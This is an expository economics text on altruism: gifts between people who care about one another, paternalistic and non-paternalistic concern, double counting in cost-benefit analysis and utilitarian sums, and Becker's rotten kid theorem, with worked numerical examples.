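An equilibrium always exists, and each person's consumption is the same in every equilibrium. For almost all weights, the gifts are also unique and never form a loop, even if we ignore the direction of each gift.

Nested concern can produce one of the exceptions. If Ann cares about Ben's overall utility, her effective weight on Cat is exactly 0.25, the same as the strength of the chain through Ben. She can give Ben $300 and let him pass on $100, or give Ben $200 and Cat $100 herself, and everyone consumes the same amount either way. Bourlès and colleagues prove that when people care only about one another's overall utilities, there is always an equilibrium without go-betweens. They suggest using this as a test, because if gifts are unique and researchers observe people who both receive and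 give, then those people do not care only about overall utilities. The test does not apply to the simple chain, where gifts are not unique and Ben may act as a go-between even though all the concern is for overall utility.

### When one person's income changes

A rise in one person's income never reduces anyone else's consumption. If Ben starts to earn $70, Ann, Ben and Cat have $770 together and consume $440, $220 and $110 respectively. Ann gains $40 because she cuts her gift from $300 to $260. Everyone's consumption would be the same if the $70 had gone to Cat. Bourlès and colleagues show that, for small changes, people connected by gifts, directly or through others, always act as if they had pooled their incomes. A tax that took $50 from Ann and gave it to Cat would change nobody's consumption, because Ann and Ben would each give $50 less.

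Redistribution between separate pools does have an effect, and it can backfire. In one example, three people have incomes of 3, 8 and 0. The second gives 3 to the third, so they consume 3, 5 and 3. A government then takes 3 from the second person, giving 2 to the first and 1 to the third. Incomes are now more equal, at 5, 5 and 1, but the second person gives only 1, so consumption becomes 5, 4 and 2. The third person is worse off because the policy took money from the only person who was helping her.

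Bourlès and colleagues ran simulations to see how often gifts would connect a whole group into a single pool. They gave 20 people random incomes and fairly strong concern for everyone else, with weights between 0.25 and 0.75. The whole group was connected in only 0.6 percent of 1,000 runs. When incomes were much more unequal, the figure was 16.7 percent. Full connection was rare because someone who is fond of a friend gives nothing while the friend is doing well enough, which would also apply to real people. A dense network of concern can therefore produce few gifts.

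## Respecting or overriding what the other person wants

In the networks that Bourlès and colleagues study, people give only money, and the recipient decides how to spend it. Many real givers limit that choice. Parents pay school fees, charities hand out meals, and grandparents send money on the understanding that it will pay for piano lessons. Whether a generous person limits the recipient's choice depends largely on whether she follows her own view of what is good for the recipient or the recipient's view.

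Hori defines non-paternalistic altruism without using utility numbers. Take two allocations in which Ann consumes exactly the same things. If everyone else likes the second at least as much as the first, then so does Ann. When Ben is the only other person, her overall utility has the form

U_A = F(x_A, U_B),

where x_A now stands for everything Ann consumes, and F never falls when U_B rises. A paternalistic altruist has a utility function of the form U_A = G(x_A, x_B), and sometimes ranks the things Ben might consume differently from how he ranks them. Hori's definition is quite demanding. If Ann cares only about Ben's private utility and Ben wants to help his brother, she would rather he kept the money, which makes her paternalistic.

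### Cash, goods and conditions

A non-paternalistic giver normally gives cash, because the recipient can use it to buy anything the giver could have bought for him. Ann, for example, gave Ben cash when she cared about his overall utility.

The economist Robert Pollak examined gifts that don't fit this argument in *Tied Transfers and Paternalistic Preferences* (1988). A tied transfer is a gift that the recipient can use for only one purpose. In Becker's model, parents care about their children's utility. *Paternalistic preferences, interpersonal transfers and reciprocity* (1994) explains that parents in Pollak's model also care directly about how much of certain goods their children consume.

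Suppose again that Ben has $100 a week and spends a tenth of whatever he has on vegetables. A version of Pollak's idea gives Ann the overall utility

U_A = v_A + a·v_B + c·ln(vegetables),

where c measures her special interest in Ben's vegetables. The table compares three gifts that each cost her $20. The last column shows how much cash Ben would like equally well.

| Ann's gift | Ben's vegetables | Everything else | Value to Ben |
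|---|---|---|---|
| $20 in cash | $12 | $108 | $20 |
| A $20 box of vegetables | $20 | $100 | about $18 |
| $2 for every $1 he spends on vegetables | $30 | $90 | about $12 |

Ann prefers the box to the cash if c is more than about 4 percent of a, and the matching offer to the box if c is more than about 13 percent of a. Even a slight paternalistic interest makes her switch from cash to goods, because the box is worth only about $2 less to Ben than the cash. A gift in kind is therefore weak evidence that the giver has little respect for the recipient's wishes.

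A giver who chooses goods over cash may not be paternalistic. Ann might give Ben vegetables because she can grow them for less than the shop price, or because she often eats at his table. In *Transfers in Kind*, Bruce and Waldman argue that a giver may also choose goods because she expects the recipient to waste cash and then ask for more.

### Fewer efficient allocations

If concern is non-paternalistic, any allocation that is efficient by people's overall utilities is also efficient by their private utilities. This requires that nobody wishes anyone else ill and that concern is weak enough for the equations to have a sensible solution.

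To see why, suppose an allocation is not efficient by private utilities. Then some other feasible allocation raises at least one person's private utility, say Ben's, and lowers nobody's. Under linear concern, everyone's overall utility is a weighted sum of private utilities. The effective weights are never negative, and Ben's weight on his own private utility is positive. The change therefore raises Ben's overall utility and lowers nobody's, so the first allocation is not efficient by overall utilities either. The same argument works if people care only about one another's private utilities.

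The reverse is false, as an example with two goods shows. Ann and Ben have 60 loaves and 60 cheeses to divide. Each has a private utility of ln(loaves) + ln(cheeses) and puts a concern weight of 0.5 on the other's overall utility. If they were egoists, a division would be efficient exactly when each person got as many loaves as cheeses, because any other division would leave them a trade that benefits both.

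Concern for each other cannot make any of those other divisions efficient, since two people who both gain from a trade are also pleased for each other. But it makes the most unequal of the egoists' efficient divisions inefficient. If Ann has 50 of each good and Ben has 10, both would like her to give him some of hers. Ann's favourite division is 40 of each for herself and 20 for Ben, and Ben's is 20 for Ann and 40 for himself. Only the equal-ratio divisions between these two are still efficient. Edgeworth's contract curve therefore shrinks with two goods as well.

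The result fails when ill will is strong. If the overall utilities are v_A − 2·v_B and v_B − 2·v_A, an equal loss of private utility makes both Ann and Ben better off overall, so they would agree to burn food that egoists would share. The result still holds with weights of −0.5, because equal gains then make both people better off.

### What markets can still do

Two theorems summarise the economic case for markets. According to the first welfare theorem, competitive trading leads to an efficient allocation. According to the second, markets can reach any efficient allocation if a government first redistributes wealth in the right way. The textbook versions assume that people care only about their own consumption.

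The second welfare theorem still holds under non-paternalistic goodwill, a case that goes back to Winter's *A simple remark on the second optimality theorem of welfare economics* (1969). Every allocation that is efficient for the altruists is also efficient for egoists with the same private utilities, so the ordinary theorem already covers it. Ann's concern for Ben doesn't change what she buys for herself from a given budget, as long as her ranking of her own purchases doesn't depend on how he fares. Heifetz and colleagues trace the general result to social monotonicity, which roughly means that people can always share out extra goods so that everyone benefits.

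The first theorem no longer holds. When Ann has 50 loaves and 50 cheeses and Ben has 10 of each, they have no reason to trade, so the market leaves them where they are, although both would prefer a more equal division. Heifetz and colleagues find the same problem for their Romeo and Juliet with weights of 2 and 1/4. Each starts with one unit of spaghetti, and the market doesn't change that. Leaving money aside, their overall utilities are then 6 and 2.5. If the more devoted lover kept only about 0.3 units and the other had the rest, both utilities would rise, to about 6.3 and 2.9. The equal division would be efficient if both weights were below 1.

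A gift could solve the problem for either couple. Gifts are less reliable in a larger group, where each giver may wait for the others to give. Heifetz and colleagues say that economists still lack a general account of when markets are efficient for people who care about one another's utility.

Paternalistic concern causes trouble for both theorems. Suppose Ben has no concern for Ann, and all that she cares about in his life is how much bread he eats:

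U_A = v_A + 0.5·ln(Ben's loaves).

One efficient division gives Ann 24 loaves and 30 cheeses and gives Ben 36 loaves and 30 cheeses. It is inefficient if only private utilities count, because both would gain if Ben swapped three loaves for three of Ann's cheeses. But Ann would refuse the swap, because she minds Ben eating less bread more than she values her own improved diet.

In a larger market, Ben could sell the loaves to somebody else and ignore the effect on Ann. Economists call such an effect, which no price reflects, an externality. At the efficient division, one more loaf for Ben is worth about 0.83 cheeses to him and another 0.42 to Ann. Together these equal the 1.25 cheeses that one more loaf of her own is worth to Ann. No single market price can match both Ben's 0.83 and Ann's 1.25. To keep this division in place, Ben would have to pay a third less for bread than Ann does, so somebody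 would have to subsidise his bread. The same reasoning applies if Ann cares specifically about Ben's safety or schooling.

Ben's purchases also affect Ann if she is non-paternalistic, but they need no correction, because whatever he likes best within his budget is also best for her. She might want to change only the size of his budget.

### Altruism without utility numbers

Dziewulski and Woźny use rankings alone to study the difference between respecting and overriding another person's wishes. They model a parent as a function that takes the child's ranking of the options and returns the ranking the parent acts on. A conformist adopts the child's ranking, and a contrarian reverses it. A paternalist acts on their own core preferences, whatever the child wants.

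One parent is more altruistic than another if the child likes the first parent's choices at least as much as the second's, for every ranking the child might have and every menu of options. Dziewulski and Woźny's first theorem turns this into a test on pairs of options. If the child strictly prefers one option to another and the less altruistic parent agrees, the more altruistic parent must agree too.

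They then call a parent altruistic if he or she is at least as altruistic, in this sense, as a paternalist with the same core preferences. Their second theorem shows that such parents are exactly those who obey the Pareto principle. If the parent's core preferences and the child's preferences both favour one option over another, the parent must favour it too. An altruist may therefore go against the child's wishes only when the parent's core preferences disagree with them.

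One of their examples is a points system. Suppose Ann is choosing a holiday for herself and her child. Her core ranking is sea, mountains, city, and the child's is mountains, city, sea. The first option in each ranking gets 3 points, the second gets 2 and the third gets 1. Ann multiplies the child's points by α and adds them to her own. She chooses the sea if α is below 0.5 and the mountains if it is above. She never chooses the city, because both of them prefer the mountains to it. A larger α makes her more altruistic, and by the third theorem it also moves her ranking further from her core preferences.

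This approach avoids the problem of Ann's choices depending on how the modeller scaled the other person's utility. It also gives a test that uses only choices. If Ann is an altruist and ever picks the sea over the mountains for a child who prefers the mountains, she must also pick the sea for a child who prefers it.

The size of a gift is a less reliable test of altruism. Dziewulski and Woźny point out that a spiteful donor might give more than a kind one to a recipient who would feel guilty about accepting it. Pocket money is a better guide if parent and child agree about the things the parent buys. If they disagree, a more altruistic parent might give less cash and make up for it by buying what the child prefers.

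The definition is easy to satisfy, since a parent who ignores the child completely never violates the Pareto principle. Dziewulski and Woźny accept that a pure paternalist counts as both altruistic and antagonistic. Their comparative notion is more informative, but it cannot rank two paternalists with different core preferences, because some children would be better off with one and some with the other.

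The theory's main limitation for nested altruism is that it covers only one-way concern. The parent responds to the child's preferences, but the child's preferences don't respond to the parent's, so no regress can arise. Dziewulski and Woźny leave two-way concern to future research. Rankings alone would not determine the outcome, because two conformists would each adopt the other's ranking, and any shared ranking would be consistent with that. Even with one-way concern, if one altruist responds to a second altruist, who responds to the child, the combined rule is altruistic when the two adults have the same core preferences but may not be when they differ.

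### What people do when they can override

Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007), in *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, asked subjects to donate to a smoker with diabetes. The patient was willing to pay something for nicotine patches, but less than the market price, and so would have preferred their cost in cash. Average donations were nonetheless 40 percent higher among subjects who could give patches than among those who could give money. When subjects could give either, more than 90 percent of the donations were patches.

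Jacobsson and colleagues confirmed these results in three further experiments, which changed the framing, offered food stamps instead of money, or offered exercise instead of patches. The food stamp result makes it less likely that donors simply didn't want to pay for cigarettes, though stamps also free up money the patient would otherwise have spent on food. Some donors may also have thought that addiction had distorted the patient's willingness to pay, and so might have been trying to serve the patient's deeper wishes.

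Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied restrictions instead of gifts. At a laboratory in Cologne, 303 subjects decided which payments later participants could choose from. One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €2 at once plus €9 in six months; or €4 at once plus €2 in six months. Subjects could advise against an option or remove it, and neither decision affected their own pay. The later participants ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing an option could not spare them the effort of resisting it.

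Across four such menus, subjects removed the least patient option 33 percent of the time, the middle one 12 percent and the most patient one 5 percent. About 38 percent of subjects never removed anything. Most of the restrictions seem to have been well meant, since subjects judged the smaller menu better for the participant in 65 percent of these cases and worse in 26 percent.

Ambuehl and colleagues then tested several explanations. Subjects intervened slightly more when every payment came a week later, although they should have intervened less if they wanted to protect people from the pull of immediate money. They took some account of what the participants wanted, and were stricter with people who called themselves impatient and regretted it than with people who were impatient and content. But they also followed their own tastes, and the more patient subjects imposed more patience. If subjects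 had been trying to save others from mistakes they made themselves, the less patient subjects would have imposed more patience, by forbidding the temptations they gave in to.

This may have been partly a misjudgement, since subjects wrongly expected other people's choices to resemble their own. Still, neither pure respect for the other person's preferences nor pure paternalism fits these results well. A formula like Pollak's, which includes both the other person's utility and the giver's own view of particular goods, comes closer.

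Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, qualifies the finding about tastes with two experiments of a different design. Subjects could let another person choose between a lottery and a safe sum, or impose one of the two. When they knew the other person's preference, they took it into account, but the results are consistent with their giving similar weight to their own. They also favoured the safe sum for its own sake. They imposed the safe sum in 79.6 percent of cases when both people preferred it, but imposed the lottery in only 52.2 percent of cases when both preferred the lottery.

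If a subject's core preferences match the choice she would make for herself, Dziewulski and Woźny's Pareto principle doesn't allow her to impose the safe sum when both she and the other person prefer the lottery. Grossmann suggests instead that people have an idea of the right option to impose on others, perhaps one that nobody could regret, and that this option can differ from what they prefer for themselves.

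The other person's knowledge mattered even more. Subjects intervened over 60 percent less often when choosers were fully informed about the lottery, so much of their paternalism seems to have been a response to the choosers' ignorance rather than to preferences the subjects disliked.

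## Counting the same benefit twice

Suppose two parents each put a concern weight of 0.5 on the private utility of their child. The child is selfish, and the parents don't care about each other. Adding up the family's overall utilities gives

(v_1 + 0.5·v_C) + (v_2 + 0.5·v_C) + v_C = v_1 + v_2 + 2·v_C.

The child's benefits count twice in the total, and each parent's count once. If an official used this kind of total to decide whom to help, a benefit of 6 to the child would count as 12 and outrank a benefit of 10 to a neighbour whom nobody else cares about.

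In a sum of overall utilities, the weight on a person's private utility is the sum of everybody's effective weights on that person. (With a concern matrix, this is the sum of one column of the inverse.) Such a total therefore gives well-loved people more weight than unloved people. If the parents also put 0.25 on each other's overall utility, the weights become 4/3 for each parent and 7/3 for the child. The child then counts only 1.75 times as much as a parent, because somebody now cares about each parent too.

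The distortion disappears when people care about one another equally. In the earlier example of three friends, the effective weights on each person are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 2. The sum of overall utilities is twice the sum of private utilities, so both sums rank the options in the same order.

### A toy that everyone wants

In *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, Kaarel Hänni gives an example in which people count a benefit twice in their own decisions. Two parents consider splitting the cost of an expensive toy. It would add 10 to their child's private utility and take 9 from each parent's. Each parent puts a weight of 1 on the child and none on the other parent, and the child is selfish. Each parent would therefore gain 1 overall and the child would gain 10, so all three want the toy, even though it would lower their total private utility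 by 8.

Each parent uses the same 10 units to justify a loss of 9. Neither would buy the toy alone, because that parent would then lose 18.

The algebra shows why agreement isn't enough here. The sum of private utilities equals

U_1 + U_2 − U_C.

Because the child's overall utility enters the private total with a minus sign, a change can raise all three overall utilities and still lower that total. This can happen only when the parents' weights on the child add up to more than 1. If each weight were 0.5, the private total would equal U_1 + U_2, and no change that both parents accepted could lower it. In general, if any combination of gains and losses is possible, unanimous agreement rules out a fall in the private total exactly when that total is a weighted sum of overall utilities with no negative weights.

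Hänni lists several situations in which agreement does protect the private total, and leaves the proofs to the reader. An agreement between two people is safe if it affects nobody else and neither cares more about the other than about themselves. An agreement in a larger group is safe if someone whose consent it requires cares about everyone affected as much as about themselves; a grandmother who cared in this way would have vetoed the toy.

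Agreement is also safe if concern is mutual (Ann's weight on Ben equals his on her) and everyone has the same total concern for the others involved. Everyone then receives the same total concern, as the three friends do. As long as nobody cares more about another person than about themselves, an agreement can be harmful only if at least two people lose privately. A single loser would agree only if the others together gained at least as much as he or she lost.

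### The larger apartment

Governments face the same problem when they decide whether a road barrier or a clean-air rule is worth its cost. Cost-benefit analysis compares a project's cost with the total amount people would pay for it, and people will often pay for benefits to others. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) cites a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, respondents would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for the whole state as to reduce it for themselves alone. Including these amounts could change whether many projects are judged worth their cost.

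In Bergstrom's example, Alice and Bob live together and keep separate budgets. A larger apartment would give Alice a study and Bob a lounge. Each would pay $100 a month for their own extra room and $50 for the other to have theirs. The extra rent is $250. The benefits are $200 if we count only what each would pay for their own room, and $300 if we also count what each would pay for the other's.

If Alice and Bob take the apartment and split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100. Each loses $25 privately and is also sorry about the other's loss, so both are worse off. The higher benefit figure, $300, includes each one's pleasure in the other's room but leaves out their displeasure at the other's rent. Including that displeasure raises the costs to $375, so the apartment still isn't worth taking, just as when $200 in private benefits is compared with $250 in rent. No other split would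 help, because two people who each care more about themselves than about the other will never agree to a change that lowers their combined private gain.

Bergstrom had reached the general result in *When is a Man's Life Worth More Than His Human Capital?* (1982), which deals with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $5 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death. Bergstrom showed that this value stays the same when people also care about others, as long as they respect how others weigh safety against money.

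Suppose an official maximises some weighted sum of people's overall utilities. Collecting terms turns it into a weighted sum of private utilities, in which people whom others love have larger weights. Now suppose the distribution of money already maximises this sum. An extra dollar then adds the same amount to the sum whoever gets it. A safety improvement worth m dollars to Bob adds as much as giving him m dollars, and the same is true of everyone else. So the official only needs to add up the private dollar values and compare the total with the cost. Other people's concern for Bob has already affected how much money he has, and it doesn't also raise the dollar value of his safety.

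This result doesn't mean that the dollar test gives people equal weight. In the toy example, suppose that each dollar a parent spends reduces that parent's private utility by one unit, so the toy costs $18. Suppose also that the family would not agree to give the child any more cash. Then an extra dollar must be worth no more than half a unit to the child, because otherwise each parent would gladly contribute 50 cents. The toy gives the child 10 units, so it is worth at least $20 to the child and passes the dollar test, even though the sum of private utilities falls by 8. The test measures benefits under the existing distribution of money, which the parents' love for the child has already shaped.

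### Projects that the private test misses

A project that passes the private test can always make everyone better off overall if the right people pay for it. But Bergstrom shows that some projects that fail the test could also benefit everyone.

One reason is that people may want to redistribute money anyway. Suppose Ann has $100 and Ben has $10, their private utilities are logarithmic, and each gives the other's private utility a weight of 0.5. A project that burned one of Ann's dollars could leave both better off if it came with a $20 gift from her to Ben, but all of the benefit would come from the gift. To exclude such cases, Bergstrom considers starting points from which no transfer of money alone would make everyone better off. Under some standard assumptions about diminishing returns, private values then at least indicate the right direction for a change in a public good. If people's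 private values for a little more of the good add up to less than its cost, no increase in it can benefit everyone.

A large project can still fail the test when it should pass. Flores (2002), in *Non-paternalistic altruism and welfare economics*, calls this a selfish test error and links it to the way public goods interact with the distribution of income. Suppose Ben uses a wheelchair, and his private utility is 20 times the square root of his weekly budget. An accessible bus route would raise this to 40 times the square root. Ann's private utility equals the number of dollars she keeps, and she gives Ben's private utility a weight of 0.5. Ben lives on the $25 a week she gives him. The route costs $40 a week. Ben would give up at most $18.75 a week for it, and Ann has no use for it herself, so it fails the private test.

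But the route makes money more useful to Ben, so Ann would then want him to have $100 a week. If she pays for the route and increases her gift, she spends $115 more, and Ben's private utility rises from 100 to 400. At a weight of 0.5, this gain is worth 150 to her. Both of them prefer the route with the larger gift, even when Ben's benefit is counted only once. The private test left out the value of the larger gift.

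### What to ask people

Milgrom (1993), in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, also held that analysts should add up private valuations. According to Bergstrom, several environmental economists found this hard to accept, and Michael Hanemann objected that an altruistic valuation is as legitimate as any other. The objection has some merit, because if Alice would really pay $50 for Bob's lounge, it seems presumptuous to tell her that she wouldn't, or that her reason doesn't count.

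Bergstrom's example answers the objection without dismissing Alice's concern. If an analyst asks Alice and Bob what each would pay for the larger apartment, each says $150, and the analyst wrongly recommends it at a rent of $250. If the analyst instead asks for the most each would pay when the other pays the same, each says $100. This answer includes all of their concern for each other, and it equals the private value because the other person's benefit and payment cancel out.

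Few real projects are so symmetrical. Bergstrom reports Per-Olov Johansson's proposal to ask people what they would pay if everyone else were taxed exactly what the project is worth to each of them. Everyone else would then be as well off as before, so someone who respects their preferences would have no reason to offer more on their behalf. In the version published in 2006, Bergstrom limits the case for private valuations to concern that respects other people's preferences in this way.

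### When people care only about safety

Suppose Alice and Bob are deciding whether to pay for a safety barrier on a road they both use. Each would pay $100 for their own safety and $50 for the other's, but this time neither minds how much the other pays. The barrier costs $250, and they split the cost. Each pays $125 for something worth $150 to them, so both are better off. The amounts are the same as in the apartment example, but here the right total is $300.

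*Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety* (Jones-Lee, 1991) shows that, within a utilitarian framework, analysts should count willingness to pay for other people's safety in full if and only if altruists care about others' safety and nothing else that affects others' utility. *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (Jones-Lee, 1992) extends the analysis to a wider range of concern. The table shows the highest cost that Alice and Bob would both accept if they split it equally. They still value each other's safety half as much as their own, and only their concern about each other's payments varies.

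| How much each minds a dollar that the other pays | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|
| Not at all | $300 |
| As much as losing 25 cents | $240 |
| As much as losing 50 cents | $200 |
| As much as losing a dollar | $150 |

In the third row, Alice and Bob care equally about each other's safety and money, and the private total of $200 is correct. In the last row, they care more about each other's money than safety, so the private total is too high. In *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, Long tries to measure how far real people's concern for each other should raise or lower the standard figure, using a multiplier from Jones-Lee's 1992 paper.

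Double counting can matter a lot in road planning. *Benevolence and the value of road safety* (Andersson and Lindberg, 2008) cites an estimate that improved safety accounts for about half of the social benefits of Swedish road projects. The paper's 1998 postal survey in Örebro included a way to tell the two kinds of concern apart. Some respondents were asked whether they would rent a device that would remove a relative's or friend's risk of death or serious injury in local traffic. Those who said yes were then asked whether they would instead pay the same amount for a voucher that the other person could spend on anything, including the device.

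Someone who respects the other person's preferences should like the voucher at least as much. But respondents accepted it only at the lower prices. This suggests that many cared about safety in particular, which fits the earlier finding that donors would rather give a smoker nicotine patches than money. *The Value of Human Life* cites safety-focused altruism to argue that government agencies are wrong to ignore what people would pay to reduce others' health risks.

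In another result from Örebro, however, people were willing to pay significantly less for a public programme that would remove the risk for everyone than for a private device that would protect only themselves. If their concern for others was limited to safety and they believed that the programme would work, they should have been willing to pay more for it. They may have doubted that it would work, or they may have worried that their neighbours would have to pay more than they thought it was worth. In the second case, they cared about their neighbours' money as well as their safety.

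If people really care only about others' safety, counting that concern in full gives them what they want, but it can override the wishes of the people they care about. Suppose Bob would pay only $100 for his own safety but accepts a $125 charge for the barrier because he also cares about Alice's safety. A third road user who also values her own safety at $100, but doesn't care about anyone else's, might have to pay the same $125. She would lose $25 because the others value her safety more highly than her money. An analyst who counts their concern in full has to decide whether they are entitled to make her pay more for her safety than it is worth to her.

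### Taxing and subsidising gifts

Counting benefits twice also affects how much a government would want to encourage gifts. Suppose Ann has $90 and Ben has nothing. Both have logarithmic private utility. Ann gives Ben's a weight of 0.5, and Ben cares only about himself, so Ann keeps $60 and gives him $30. The government can subsidise the gift, so that Ann pays only part of each dollar Ben receives, and recover the cost through a fixed tax on her. The best subsidy depends on which utilities the government adds up.

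| What the government maximises | Ann's consumption | Ben's consumption | Subsidy on each dollar Ben receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's overall utility alone | $60 | $30 | none |
| The sum of private utilities | $45 | $45 | 50 cents |
| The sum of overall utilities | $36 | $54 | 67 cents |

In the second row, the subsidy makes up for the half of Ben's benefit that Ann ignores. Hänni tentatively proposes a general rule of this kind, under which the government multiplies an action's effect on another person by 1 minus the decision-maker's weight on that person, then prices the result. In the third row, the government gives Ben's private utility a weight of 1.5, and he ends up richer than the person supporting him.

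Louis Kaplow's *A Note on Subsidizing Gifts* (1995) argues that if society counts the utilities of both giver and recipient, people give too little, because a giver takes account of the recipient's gain only as far as she cares about it. Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning applied similar reasoning to bequests by altruistic parents in *Progressive Estate Taxation* (2010). If only the parents' utilities count, the government in their model should neither tax nor subsidise bequests. If children also count directly, it should subsidise bequests at a marginal rate that falls as the bequest gets larger. The rate falls because a government that counts children directly also wants to limit inequality among them, while each parent in the model cares only about his or her own child.

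As the second row shows, the sum of private utilities, which counts everyone once, supports a subsidy whenever the parent's weight on the child is below 1. Adding up overall utilities counts the child's benefit twice, because it also appears in the parent's utility. This double counting affects the size of the subsidy, but it affects whether one is justified only when the weight is 1 or more. At a weight of 1, a government that adds up private utilities would leave the gift alone, while one that adds up overall utilities would still pay half of it.

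In these figures, giving is an ordinary cost to the giver. If she also enjoys the act of giving, whether to include that warm glow in the total is a further question.

### Excluding preferences about other people

Utilitarians think we should promote the sum of everyone's well-being, so they need to decide whether concern for others belongs in that sum. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for summing across people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that his theorem applies standard axioms for choice under risk to moral judgements and to judgements about each individual. It adds the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. It follows that moral value is a sum of utility numbers, one for each person.

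Harsanyi originally stated the theorem in terms of preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome and restate it in terms of what is good for each person. Everyone prefers to buy the toy, so a principle about preferences requires us to call the purchase better. But if a parent's good is his or her private utility, the toy is good for the child and bad for both parents, and a principle about people's good doesn't settle whether the purchase is better. To give people equal weight, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, according to which it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. If we measured well-being by overall utility, this principle would bring the double counting back.

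Ronald Dworkin made an influential case for leaving such preferences out in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what one enjoys oneself, from external preferences, about what other people should have. In one of his examples, a community must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Suppose 10 swimmers and 12 theatregoers would each gain 3 from the building they prefer. The theatre wins by 36 to 30. If 8 admirers each add 1 to the pool's total, the pool wins by 38 to 36, and the theatregoers lose because fewer people are fond of them. Dworkin thought that votes could not separate the two kinds of preference in practice, and he saw rights as a protection against decisions that probably rest on external ones.

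In *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), H. L. A. Hart denied that this was double counting, because the swimmer and the admirer each have their own preference and each preference counts once. He thought that excluding the admirer's preference was what treated people unequally, since it ignores him because of what he wants.

Hart is right that nobody votes twice, but Dworkin's complaint is about how much influence the swimmer's enjoyment has on the result. Both descriptions are accurate, and which to use depends on what the total should measure. The admirer's wish belongs in the total if it measures how far people get what they want, but if it measures how well people's lives go, his wish counts only to the extent that fulfilling it makes his own life better.

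The strongest argument for counting is that exclusion can go against what everyone wants. An official who stopped the parents from buying the toy would please none of the three people affected. A defender of exclusion can reply that the total is needed for weighing one person's claims against another's and doesn't entitle anyone to run a family's affairs. If the family asks the town to buy the toy, the parents lose nothing, and each member's overall utility rises by 10. The town should still compare a benefit of 10, not 30, with what it could do for a child who has no parents.

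This reply works less well when a government has to make a decision that affects only the people who agree on it. Suppose a town of devoted parents votes unanimously to replace its park with a playground, a change that would lower the residents' private utilities. An official who overrules them can't claim to be protecting anyone else.

### Kindness and malice

Most people are more willing to exclude malicious preferences than kind ones, and so was Harsanyi at first. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, arguing that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others. In *Problems with Act-Utilitarianism and with Malevolent Preferences* (1988), he followed Dworkin and excluded all external preferences, including kind ones.

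The algebra supports the broader exclusion if the aim is to count everyone equally. Suppose there are three children and one dose of medicine. The first child has two parents who each give her welfare a weight of 0.5, nobody cares about the second, and two neighbours each give the third child's welfare a weight of −0.5. In a sum of overall utilities, the children have weights of 2, 1 and 0. One more hostile neighbour would make the third child's weight negative, so that hurting her would raise the total. Excluding only malice changes the weights to 2, 1 and 1. The first child would still get the medicine even if one of the others needed it almost twice as much.

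Someone might still treat kindness and malice differently, excluding malice because satisfying a cruel wish is bad in itself. This reason doesn't apply to a parent's love, but it also doesn't justify giving extra weight to children because other people love them.

Exclusion still lets us count the harm that grief does. If the first child dies, her parents may lose sleep, fall ill or find nothing worth doing for years. These harms make the parents' own lives go worse, so they belong in private utility. The first child may have a somewhat stronger claim to the medicine, because more people would suffer if she didn't get it. Her own welfare still has a weight of 1 in the total, and the extra strength of her claim comes from the harm to her parents.

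Under the same distinction, some of the malice still counts, because a neighbour who enjoys seeing the third child suffer has a more pleasant afternoon. Leaving his wish out of the total doesn't remove his pleasure from it. To exclude the pleasure as well, we need Harsanyi's original claim that hostile feelings deserve no weight, which is a moral judgement unrelated to double counting.

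## Becker's rotten kid theorem and where it fails

Family members sometimes act without consulting each other, and some may be selfish. Becker argued in 1974 that a selfish child can still be harmless. If a caring parent gives money to everyone else in the family after they have acted, each of them gains by making the family's total income as large as possible. Becker called this the rotten kid theorem.

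### Why Tom leaves the scooter alone

A parent has $100, and her children, Tom and Sue, have $20 each. Each person's private utility is the number of dollars they consume, and the children care only about themselves. The parent's overall utility is

U_P = ln v_P + ln v_T + ln v_S,

so she evens out consumption as far as she can. The family has $140 in all. She gives each child $26.67, and all three consume $46.67.

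Tom could sell Sue's $15 scooter for $10. He would then have $30, and Sue would have $5. But the family's total would fall to $135, and the parent would bring everyone to $45 by giving Tom $15 and Sue $40. Tom would gain $10 from the sale but lose $11.67 in gifts, so he doesn't sell the scooter. He would even give up $10 of his own money if Sue gained $15 as a result, because everyone would then consume $48.33.

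Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, sets out the proof for any number of children. It works backwards from the parent's decision.

1. Once the children have acted, the family's total income m is fixed. As long as the parent is giving money to both children, it doesn't matter who earned what, because she can offset any difference by changing her gifts. Tom's consumption therefore depends only on the total, and we can write it as x_T(m).
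2. Assume that each person's consumption is a normal good for the parent, which means that she wants more of it when the family has more to spend. Then x_T(m) rises with m.
3. Tom foresees all this. If a stands for everyone's actions, he wants x_T(m(a)) to be as large as possible, so he does whatever makes m(a) as large as possible. Sue does the same.

The parent doesn't have to treat everyone equally. If she kept half of the family's income and let each child have a quarter, Tom would consume $35 if he behaved and $33.75 if he sold the scooter. She also doesn't have to threaten him or announce rewards. She doesn't need to know who sold the scooter, since she only looks at how much money each child has.

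The second step can fail, as Becker recognised. With a little more money, the parent might send Sue to an expensive school and cut Tom's allowance to help pay for it, in which case Tom would prefer the family to stay poorer.

### A parent with less to give

The first step assumes that the parent is giving money to both children. She can add to Tom's income but can't take any away. If she has only $30, the family has $70 in total. When the children behave, she gives each of them $3.33, and everyone consumes $23.33. If Tom sells the scooter, he has $30. The parent then gives him nothing, so she and Sue split what is left, consuming $17.50 each. Tom sells because it leaves him $6.67 better off.

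In this example, the parent needs more than $50 to keep Tom from selling the scooter. If she has between $20 and $50, she gives to both children when they behave, but Tom still sells it. It is therefore not enough that she gives to every child when they all behave. Bergstrom assumes that the parent is rich enough to give to every child whatever the children do.

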